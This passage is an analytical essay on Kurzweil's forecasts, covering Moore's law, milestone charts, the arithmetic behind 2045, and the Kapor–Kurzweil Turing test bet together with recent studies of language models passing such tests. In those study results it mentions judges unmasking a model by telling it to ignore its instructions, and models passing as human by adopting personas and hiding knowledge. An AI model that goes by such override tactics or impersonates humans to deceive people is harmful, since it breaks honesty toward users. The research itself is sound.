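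In his projections from 2000 onward, Kurzweil also switches from counting calculations on ordinary processors to counting those on circuits specialised for neural networks. He assumes these circuits are at least 100 times cheaper per calculation, which he equates to about six years of progress.

The fitted curve also doesn't match the model. In the curve's formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over a century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computation should have grown only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2 per cent a year. It actually grew from the price of some tabulating machines to the revenue of a worldwide industry. The extra spending must have produced far less acceleration than the model implies, which fits Paul Allen's later argument that progress gets harder as it goes on.

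### The semiconductor record

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi examined chip data and concluded that the popular versions of Moore's law had never been valid. In 1965, Gordon Moore claimed that the number of components on the most economical chips doubled every year. In 1975, he revised this to a doubling every two years on the most complex chips. By the 1980s, people were quoting a doubling time of 18 months.

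Tuomi compared these figures with Intel's own. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Doubling every 18 months would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on a chip by 2000 than the 42 million on the Pentium 4. The actual doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 chip was introduced, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Transistor counts then jumped, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Processor speed in instructions per second doubled only about every three years from 1971, and did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

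He also showed how easily the choice of dates can make a chart's trend look straight. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be plotted at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, when its sales peaked. Most charts of Moore's law do not indicate which kind of date they use. Kurzweil's curve rises by a factor of more than 20 over seven years around 1980.

Kurzweil's best defence is that he tracks speed per dollar, and treats transistor counts as only one contribution to it, alongside improvements in how processors handle instructions and memory. A few irregular years also matter little to a trend that covers fourteen powers of ten. However, *Measuring Moore's Law*, a study of prices and costs in the industry, finds that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year on average. At that pace the number of transistors a dollar buys doubles every two to three years, so much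 of Kurzweil's yearly doubling has to come from faster circuits and better designs.

Tuomi's other point concerns N, the spending term. He argues that the chip industry grew for decades as if demand had no limit, and that this was an unusual economic condition, not a law of nature. In 1983 customers told Intel they would need far more chips than it had ever thought it could make. The industry built the factories, but demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted. Prices collapsed, and Intel cut a third of its workforce. The episode shows that Kurzweil's second exponential depends on people continuing to want more computing, though it does not refute him, because growth resumed.

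### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil's book often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth becomes explosive, and places the present near it. Kelly objected on his site The Technium that an exponential has no special point. Because 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, moving ten doublings along the curve has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis. People in 1950 and 2000 who each scaled the chart to their own time would draw the same picture, with the knee just before the present.

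When Kurzweil conceded this, he redefined the knee as the level at which smooth growth begins to transform the world. His example was the growth of the internet in the 1990s. This is a reasonable answer, since a smooth rise can have sudden effects, as when a river overflows its banks. But the chart cannot show where the knee is, because that depends on what people do with the technology at each level.

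### S-curves and ceilings

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected the data behind the first charts in Kurzweil's book and became one of its harshest reviewers. Modis (2006) argues in *The Singularity Myth* that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He argues that natural growth follows the logistic curve, an S-curve in which the growth rate is proportional to both the amount already grown and the amount left before the ceiling.

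Modis tried to work out how far away the ceilings are by looking at growth that people had once called explosive, such as world population and American oil production. He estimated that each had reached between 3 and 28 per cent of its ceiling when it began to look explosive, and concluded that a trend at this point, its knee, has less than a hundredfold growth left. If computing power reached 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, it would level off at around 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil forecasts 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

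An obvious weakness of this argument is that Modis uses the knee to calculate ceilings, even though he says that nobody can define it rigorously. His forecasts of ceilings have also done badly. In Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold from then on. Our World in Data reports that transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for more than half a century, a pace at which they grow eightfold in six years. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of people in the United States, not much above 67 per cent in the European Union and, for a time, 33 per cent elsewhere. Use has since gone well past all three levels.

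Modis's reply to the idea of successive S-curves is stronger. He argues that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. Italian railways grew in three waves and the stable chemical elements were discovered in four, and then both processes ended. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) adds that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, and he estimates that these lulls last about as long as the periods of fast growth.

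Kurzweil answers that no lull is necessary, because investment flows into the next paradigm while the old one is still maturing. He gives the transistor radio as an example, and the history of computing supports him. Modis's case is stronger outside computing. He points out that there is no longer any demand for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, so growth can stop because people have enough, long before it reaches physical limits.

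Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about the American economy, whose output the book presents as growing exponentially. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the same data and found that the S-curve's error was about a third of the exponential's, by a standard statistical measure. An S-curve has one more adjustable number, so it can always fit at least as well, but that alone rarely produces so large a gap. Modis also objects that Kurzweil judges his fits by R², a measure of correlation that can be close to its maximum of 1 even when the data bend steadily away from the line. Even a slight bend can cause a large error in a forecast that extends the line by decades.

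### The milestone charts

Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, but most of his measurements come from fields that handle information or make things smaller. In 2001 he reported that the capacity of wireless communication doubled every 10 to 11 months and that the parts of machines shrank by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. To show acceleration on the largest scale, he used lists of milestones, from the first life to the internet, and plotted the time between them.

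He cites 15 sources for these and describes them as independent, but Modis, who assembled the lists, says that not all of them were. One had no dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. Some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen others. Only one, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, covered the whole period with dates. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* calls the result the Kurzweil–Modis series, although Modis rejects Kurzweil's conclusion from it.

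Modis grouped 302 entries into 28 milestones. Each milestone's age, counted back from 2000, is on average a little less than half that of the one before it. The Renaissance is 539 years back, the Industrial Revolution 223, modern physics and the car 100, and the transistor and nuclear energy 50. If the pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would fall before 2000, which is only the year Modis counted back from. He himself suspected that the pattern could arise solely because people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. Someone had told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list.

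The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such charts just connect arbitrarily chosen dots. Kurzweil replied on Edge with the example of computers. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some machine from 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001, and said that more data points only make the succession of S-curves clearer. This is convincing for computers, whose prices and speeds anyone can look up, but it does not answer Lanier's objection to a list that runs from the first flowers to the printing press.

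Kelly had cited the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of one of the charts. Kurzweil objected that nobody can extend a line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic, and that the charts show only that change has accelerated. Rough data can support this modest claim if the bias of memory is small. But if the charts show only acceleration, they don't support any date for the singularity.

Modis fitted two curves to the milestones to forecast the next ones. An exponential curve put them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2022. An S-curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He thought the one expected around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. If that milestone is instead dated to the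 spread of AI systems in the early 2020s, it came less than 30 years after the internet, which came 45 years after the milestone before it. That would mean change is still accelerating, but far more slowly than the exponential fit required.

### The rate of invention

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a much longer list and reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2005 paper, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he took about 7,200 innovations from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

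Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary and the result as meaningless. The objection is fair but applies equally to his own milestones. A chronology reflects what its editors consider important, and they may not yet recognise the importance of recent work. It also lists the transistor once, however much cheaper and faster transistors later became, while Kurzweil's price-performance curve tracks only those improvements.

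Huebner also measures innovations per person, while Kurzweil's law is about the total. The world had roughly 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the rate per person could fall by three quarters while the total number of innovations per year still rose. Huebner's figures are stronger evidence against the mechanism behind the law than against the law itself. If each stage of technology makes the next one easier to reach, people with better tools should each produce more innovations, but by his count they produced fewer.

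## How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil dated the Singularity by estimating when the computing capacity that people build in a single year would far exceed the capacity of all human brains. He needed this estimate because the law of accelerating returns does not give a date by itself. The calculation takes about a page and requires no math harder than multiplication.

### The sum

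AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructed the argument step by step in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The arithmetic runs as follows:

1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ cps. Ten billion brains perform 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps.
3. People spent more than $10¹¹ a year on computing in 2005 and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
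4. The machines built in one year in the early 2030s therefore add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps. With spending still at $10¹² a year, one year's machines add 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps.
6. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, so each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil set the date at 2045 because he judged that parity in the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly, but that a billionfold lead would. He treated the human side of the comparison as nearly constant, writing in *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) that even changes to the human genome would not raise the brain's capacity appreciably.

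He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps per $1,000, which assumes specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. Including the idle computers in this sum counts the same capacity twice, because step 4 already counts every new machine at full speed.

### The growth it requires

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, so price-performance would have to double every five to six months to get there within 12 to 15 years. Kurzweil's other projections in the same chapter imply different rates. In the table, "early 2030s" means 2032.

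| Period | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2025 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁶ | 10 months |
| 2025 to 2032 | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 25 months |
| 2032 to 2045 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ | 5 months |

Nothing in the law explains why progress should slow sharply and then speed up. The 10¹⁷ figure was probably just cautious. If the last period starts from 10²⁰ instead, the doubling time is about eight months, close to the pace of Kurzweil's 2001 formula in the 2040s. But even that formula gives only 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000 in 2045, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ target, which it reaches late in 2048. A four-year difference is small for a forecast of this kind, but it means that 2045 is a less precise date than the calculation makes it look.

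### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil expected ordinary processors to deliver 10¹⁶ cps per $1,000 by 2025. The research group Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips of 2025, at $37,000 for about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, roughly a seventieth of the forecast, even though the B200 is specialised for AI and the forecast did not assume specialised chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, but that figure uses the price Google pays its suppliers. Neither price includes the servers and buildings that the chips need.

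Computing power per dollar is also growing much more slowly than Kurzweil's calculation requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, doubling every 32 months. Price data show a similar rate for Nvidia's chips. The H100, which first appears in the sales records for the third quarter of 2022, performs 79 billion operations per second per dollar, and the B200, which appears nine quarters later, performs 135 billion, a gain of 27 per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year from the B200 onward, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps in about 2050 and 10²⁶ in about 2129.

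Kurzweil updated his figures in a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). An inflation-adjusted dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in his latest figure, which implies a doubling every 18 or 19 months. He called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant rate of growth, whereas his main finding in 2001 was that the line bends upward. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2085. He also said that computing gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which would bring the date forward to 2063, but he kept his forecast of 2045.

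### Which operations count

Kurzweil's figure for 2024 is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000. The 2001 formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 170 times as much, and passes 1.35 × 10¹⁴ in 2017.

How much this counts against the formula depends on which kind of calculation is meant. From 2000 onward, the formula counts neural-network calculations and includes Kurzweil's hundredfold efficiency gain. If the 135 billion were ordinary calculations, a fair comparison would multiply them by 100, which would almost close the gap.

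However, 135 billion looks like a figure for an AI chip. The B200 matches it, and Google's earlier TPU v5e comes to about 145 billion at Epoch AI's price. The figure already reflects the lower cost of specialised operations, so multiplying it by 100 would count that saving twice, and the gap of 170 remains. The gap may be twice as large, because chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a single neural connection needs both.

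A chip's operations per dollar also depend on how many bits each number has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts peak operations on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, and explains that a chip's peak speed usually falls in proportion as the numbers get longer. The B200's 135 billion operations per dollar would fall to about 68 billion at 16 bits and 34 billion at 32. Eight bits are enough for much of the work inside a neural network, but not for engineering calculations or a company's accounts. The line from 1939 to the present therefore joins machines that did different kinds of work, and anyone who extends it has to choose which kind to follow. The comparison with brains is uncertain for the same reason, since nobody knows how many bits one calculation in a brain is equivalent to.

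### When the capacity will arrive

Kurzweil's calculation is based on total computing capacity, so extra spending can make up for prices that fall slowly, and to some extent it already has. He expected spending on all computing to be $1 trillion a year by 2030. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres alone to approach that rate in 2026, though today's dollars are worth less than those of 2005.

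Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, which performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million in 2025. Those sales added 2.6 × 10²² operations per second of capacity.

Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. It also sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. An earlier estimate, covering 2022 to 2025, was 3.3-fold a year. The table applies three growth rates from the 2025 starting point, the lowest of which assumes that spending stays flat and only the chips improve.

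| Growth in capacity sold | 10²⁶ cps a year | 10³⁵ cps a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 2032 | 2049 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2034 | 2057 |
| 1.3-fold a year | 2056 | 2135 |

At the present pace, computing sales would match the capacity of all human brains in 2034, close to Kurzweil's date, and reach a billion times that capacity about twelve years later than he predicted. He expected most of the growth to come from cheaper computing, but more of it has come from larger budgets.

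Budgets cannot grow like this for long. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If $1 trillion in 2026 grew at that rate, it would reach about $70 trillion in 2034, while the world economy now produces little more than $100 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues that the fastest-growing AI companies will soon be using such a large share of the world's chips that their growth will depend on total chip production. Sustaining their fourfold yearly growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The calculation that gives 2057 therefore already assumes roughly the kind of economic transformation whose date it was meant to estimate.

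Another Epoch AI figure gives some support to the 2045 date. Jason Li reported in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak operations are evidently an incomplete measure of how much newer chips have improved. Growth of 4.6-fold a year from the 2025 starting point would reach the equivalent of 10³⁵ in 2044. But this projection extends one year's growth, on one kind of task, over nineteen years, and the limit on budgets applies here as well.

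Energy is another difficulty. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, so it performs about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10³⁵ operations per second would need 2.4 × 10²² watts, about a billion times the power the world uses today. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the sunlight reaching the Earth is 10,000 times what people need, but these machines would use 100,000 times that sunlight. To run them on today's energy supply, each operation would have to use less than a tenth of the energy that an ordinary computer must release as heat, by the laws of thermodynamics, whenever it erases a single bit.

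Kurzweil's answer to this was reversible computing. A reversible machine keeps its intermediate results and then runs the calculation backwards instead of erasing them, so in principle it gives off almost no heat. Researchers had demonstrated the principle by 2005. But his calculation also depends on factories producing such machines in bulk by the 2040s, at prices that halve every few months. The leading AI chips of 2026 still erase bits.

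### The brain estimate

Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for the human brain is based on programs that copy what a small part of the brain does. The amount of computing each program needs is scaled up to the whole brain.

Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this work, which gives nearly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who builds models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps). The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10¹⁴.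 At the University of Texas, a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, needed 10⁸ cps. Scaling that up to the whole brain's 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil added a margin and settled on 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He reached a similar number in 2001 by counting connections: 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶. Copying a particular person's mind would require far more detail, so he allowed about 1,000 calculations for every signal that crosses a connection, which raises the total to 10¹⁹.

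Kurzweil thought the agreement between the methods supported the result. The support is weaker than it looks, because the three simulations cover only seeing, hearing and movement, not planning or reasoning, and all of them rely on the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the simulated regions. The estimates also depend on how efficient the programs are, so a more efficient program for detecting edges would make the brain's computing power appear lower.

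For the date, though, these uncertainties matter less than one might expect. The next table assumes 2.5-fold growth a year in capacity sold.

| cps per brain | Basis | Matches all brains | A billion times all brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Retina, hearing | 2029 | 2052 |
| 10¹⁵ | Cerebellum | 2031 | 2054 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's choice | 2034 | 2057 |
| 10¹⁹ | Detailed model of every neuron | 2042 | 2064 |

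The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, yet the dates differ by only about 13 years. Kurzweil similarly calculated in the book that an error of a factor of 1,000 would delay the Singularity by about eight years. At the present growth rate of capacity, the delay would be seven and a half years. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would be 26 years.

In the 2024 interview he seemed to lower the estimate to a ten-thousandth of 10¹⁶, saying that it takes "about a trillion" calculations per second to do what human beings can do. At his own price, that would cost about $7. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since he was describing a chart of calculations per dollar and the trend he gave reaches that level in about 2028 or 2029, which fits his prediction of human-level AI in 2029. If so, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ cps, in line with the simulations from 2005.

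### Why a billion?

AI Impacts found several gaps in the argument. Kurzweil compares all the brains that exist with only the computers built in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody scraps a machine, the total in use is about 1.7 times the latest year's sales, so correcting this brings each date forward by only roughly six months. AI Impacts also notes that machines can have better memories than people, and share knowledge more easily, without being better at thinking overall.

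The main objection is that Kurzweil's threshold is arbitrary. By his figures, people in the early 2030s will be adding as much computing power each year as the whole human race has. AI Impacts could not see why that would not transform the world if the events of the mid-2040s would. Kurzweil's arithmetic gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion times human capacity. A thousand or a trillion times would have been just as easy to defend and would have given a different date.

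Kurzweil gave a reason for expecting a delay. A set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near* calls the merger of people with their technology "just the precursor". Self-improvement of the kind Good described comes next, and the Singularity arrives when people without enhancements can no longer follow. A billionfold lead can then serve as a safety margin, because the change must surely have happened by the time machines reach it. AI Impacts agreed that the number might make sense as an upper bound. Even if a brain needed 10¹⁹ cps and software wasted 99.9 per cent of the hardware, machines would still have a thousandfold lead.

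The exact threshold also matters little if growth is as fast as Kurzweil assumed. On his figures, annual production reaches a thousand times human capacity in about 2036, a million times in 2041 and a billion times in 2045. At the present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, those dates become 2042, 2049 and 2057, so the threshold matters more.

This defence weakens the claim from "in 2045" to "by 2045". Even the weaker claim holds only if the hardware arrives on time and the software keeps up with it, which Paul Allen disputed. It also relies on machines redesigning themselves, but the calculation doesn't include when that starts or how long it takes. If machines can redesign themselves soon after parity, it is odd to expect more than a decade of steady growth along the old trend before the Singularity, and if they can't, it is unclear why a billion times as much hardware would produce one.

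Kurzweil has since changed the threshold but kept the date. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045, "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". If that means a million brains' worth of computing for each of ten billion people, the total is 10³² cps, a thousandth of what his 2005 calculation required for the same year. At the present rate of growth, annual sales of computing capacity would reach that total in 2049.

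## The 2029 forecast and the Turing test bet

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is easier to test than his forecast for 2045 because he bet money on it. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, runs the wager as the first of its long-term bets. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

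Alan Turing proposed the test in a 1950 paper to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could answer. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. If judges cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Turing left most of the details open. He mentioned five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures were part of a prediction about computers around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

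### Kapor's doubts and Kurzweil's answers

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. He thought it far less likely that a machine could combine things in new ways, or talk about everything people talk about. People have bodies, senses and feelings, which shape what they think. A computer has none of these, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about experiences it had never had.

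Kapor also asked how a computer would acquire the knowledge it needed. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that a machine could not get most of what they know about the physical and emotional world from books, because that knowledge is tacit and nobody has written it down.

Kurzweil's plan was to study the brain region by region and build machines that use the same methods. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, Kurzweil (2002) said that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that responding to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason why engineers could not understand the biology behind it. Consciousness in the deeper sense did not matter for the bet, because the Turing test measures performance. He found Kapor's point about book learning the most compelling,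 and answered that machines could also learn by dealing with people directly and watching them over the web.

Kurzweil also argued that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, because it would have to invent a life history, and a false history is harder to defend than a true one.

### The rules of the wager

Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. The test is run by a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor (or their stand-ins) and a third member they choose together, who holds a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who are strangers to the judges and compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all lie about their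 lives.

Judges and foils must be people without genetic or machine enhancement. The rules count using an external computer as enhancement, so a judge probably could not ask a chatbot for help in spotting the machine.

The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

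Suppose the judges rank the computer 4, 2 and 2, so its median is 2. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer loses to the first, ties with the second and beats the third, so it meets the second condition. This condition makes it harder for a machine to win just because the judges are generous, since a judge who calls all four candidates human still has to rank them.

The rules do not specify how to combine the results of several trials, and this could decide the bet. Suppose each judge, after two hours, still mistakes the machine for a person one time in three, and the judges err independently. At least two of the three are then wrong in 7 trials out of 27, or 26 per cent. The machine has a 59 per cent chance of meeting the first condition at least once in three trials, but less than a 2 per cent chance of meeting it in all three.

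Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 by raising the money for it, but the foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one. Kurzweil wins the bet if a machine validly passes the test before the end of 2029, so an early failure would cost him only the money spent on that session. No official session appears to have taken place by December 2026.

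### Tests of language models

Kurzweil long expected people to claim too early that a computer had passed the Turing test. In a mock news report that Kurzweil Technologies reproduces, he imagined the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky dismissing such a claim because the judge did not know the field and had too little time. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil tried it himself. In the part of the conversation that Business Insider printed, the program kept replying that he had not said where he lived, although he had told it several times. He refused to claim victory in the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

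The claims about language models are much better founded. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then choose which one was human. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent of its games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent, which shows that they were not just guessing.

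These games were short. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports a median of eight messages a game and adds a study in which 205 people chatted for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the new study used GPT-5, which interrogators picked as the human 59 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 had scored 73 per cent in the short games, but because the model changed as well as the time, the drop does not show that extra time helps interrogators. LLaMa-3.1 allows a fairer comparison, since it played both the short and the 15-minute games with the same persona, against people from the same recruitment service. Its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

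In earlier three-party tests, however, Jones and Bergen report that people identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. In one of these tests, judges questioned GPT-4-Turbo for longer, and nearly all of them identified it. The models were weaker and had different instructions, so the longer questioning may not fully explain the result.

The longest recent test, with games of 30 to 100 minutes, took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the machine, 16 chose wrongly and 3 could not decide.

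That looks close to the wager's two hours, but the players typically asked only about five questions each, while also answering another player's questions. The software also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue. With only 36 judges, the result is imprecise, and judges in a larger study could be right about two thirds of the time.

| Test | What each judge faces | Time | Result |
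|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 | One person, one machine | Up to 5 minutes for both | Judges pick the machine in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 | One person, one machine | 15 minutes for both | Judges pick the machine in 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 | One person, one machine | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
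| The wager | Three people, one machine | 2 hours for each | No session yet |

Other studies suggest that people can still tell machines from humans somewhat better than chance. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a machine. Players who chatted with a machine recognised it 60 per cent of the time. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, from conversation to describing pictures, and found that the gap between people and machines is narrowing.

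### What a better judge would do

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few people tried either. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, which counts against Kapor's view that such questions would expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model can imitate such accounts because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

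Kapor was partly right about experience. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly. In their own study, judges who looked for signs of a body or a physical setting were right exactly as often as they were wrong. Those who relied on colloquial language and other features of style did worse than chance. One judge took the machine for the human partly because it used the Finnish equivalent of "gonna".

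Two hours with a prepared judge would be a much harder test than any of these. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would run to about 180 messages, so the judge could return to an old answer, set a long task or notice that a witness claiming to be a shop assistant knows a lot of organic chemistry. Jones and Bergen found no sign that people who knew more about language models were better at identifying them, but they did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let people practise with feedback. The wager's committee could appoint experts as judges, and Kapor or his stand-in has one of its three votes.

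Forecasters nonetheless favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and by October 2025 some 525 of them gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. On a related question, about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, their median date was May 2029, close to the deadline. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more cautious, and in July 2025 *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent. That market resolves in Kurzweil's favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders also had to consider whether anyone would organise the test properly. Both sites' forecasts predate the Finnish study and the 15-minute results.

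### Seeming human and being intelligent

Kurzweil has long treated passing the Turing test, under the right rules, as proof of human-level intelligence. The reasoning goes back to Turing, who thought that if people could not tell a machine from a human in conversation, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. An open conversation can also cover almost any subject, so a machine cannot prepare for a fixed list of questions.

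The results for GPT-4.5 show a problem with this, because the model doubled its score with the same knowledge by changing its manner. It scored 73 per cent when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, but 36 per cent when given only some background information and a simple instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

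Jones and Bergen reply that style cannot be the whole explanation. In each game the machine competes with a real person, so it has to seem more human than that person, and slang alone would not be enough if it could not follow the conversation. They also point out that every AI system needs some kind of instruction. These are good reasons to count the result as a pass, but weaker reasons to think the test measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that it measures how well a machine fits people's idea of a human.

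Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models had the ability to appear human, but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take. The Finnish study complicates this. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of the experiment and let it write its own persona, and it performed competitively.

Kurzweil's argument that a machine must surpass people to impersonate them also looks weaker now. Language models turned out to be able to make up a life story easily, but it is harder for them to hide their knowledge. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged the witness who lacked some piece of knowledge to be the human. A test that rewards a machine for hiding its knowledge cannot show how far its abilities exceed an ordinary person's.

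### What AI can and cannot do in late 2026

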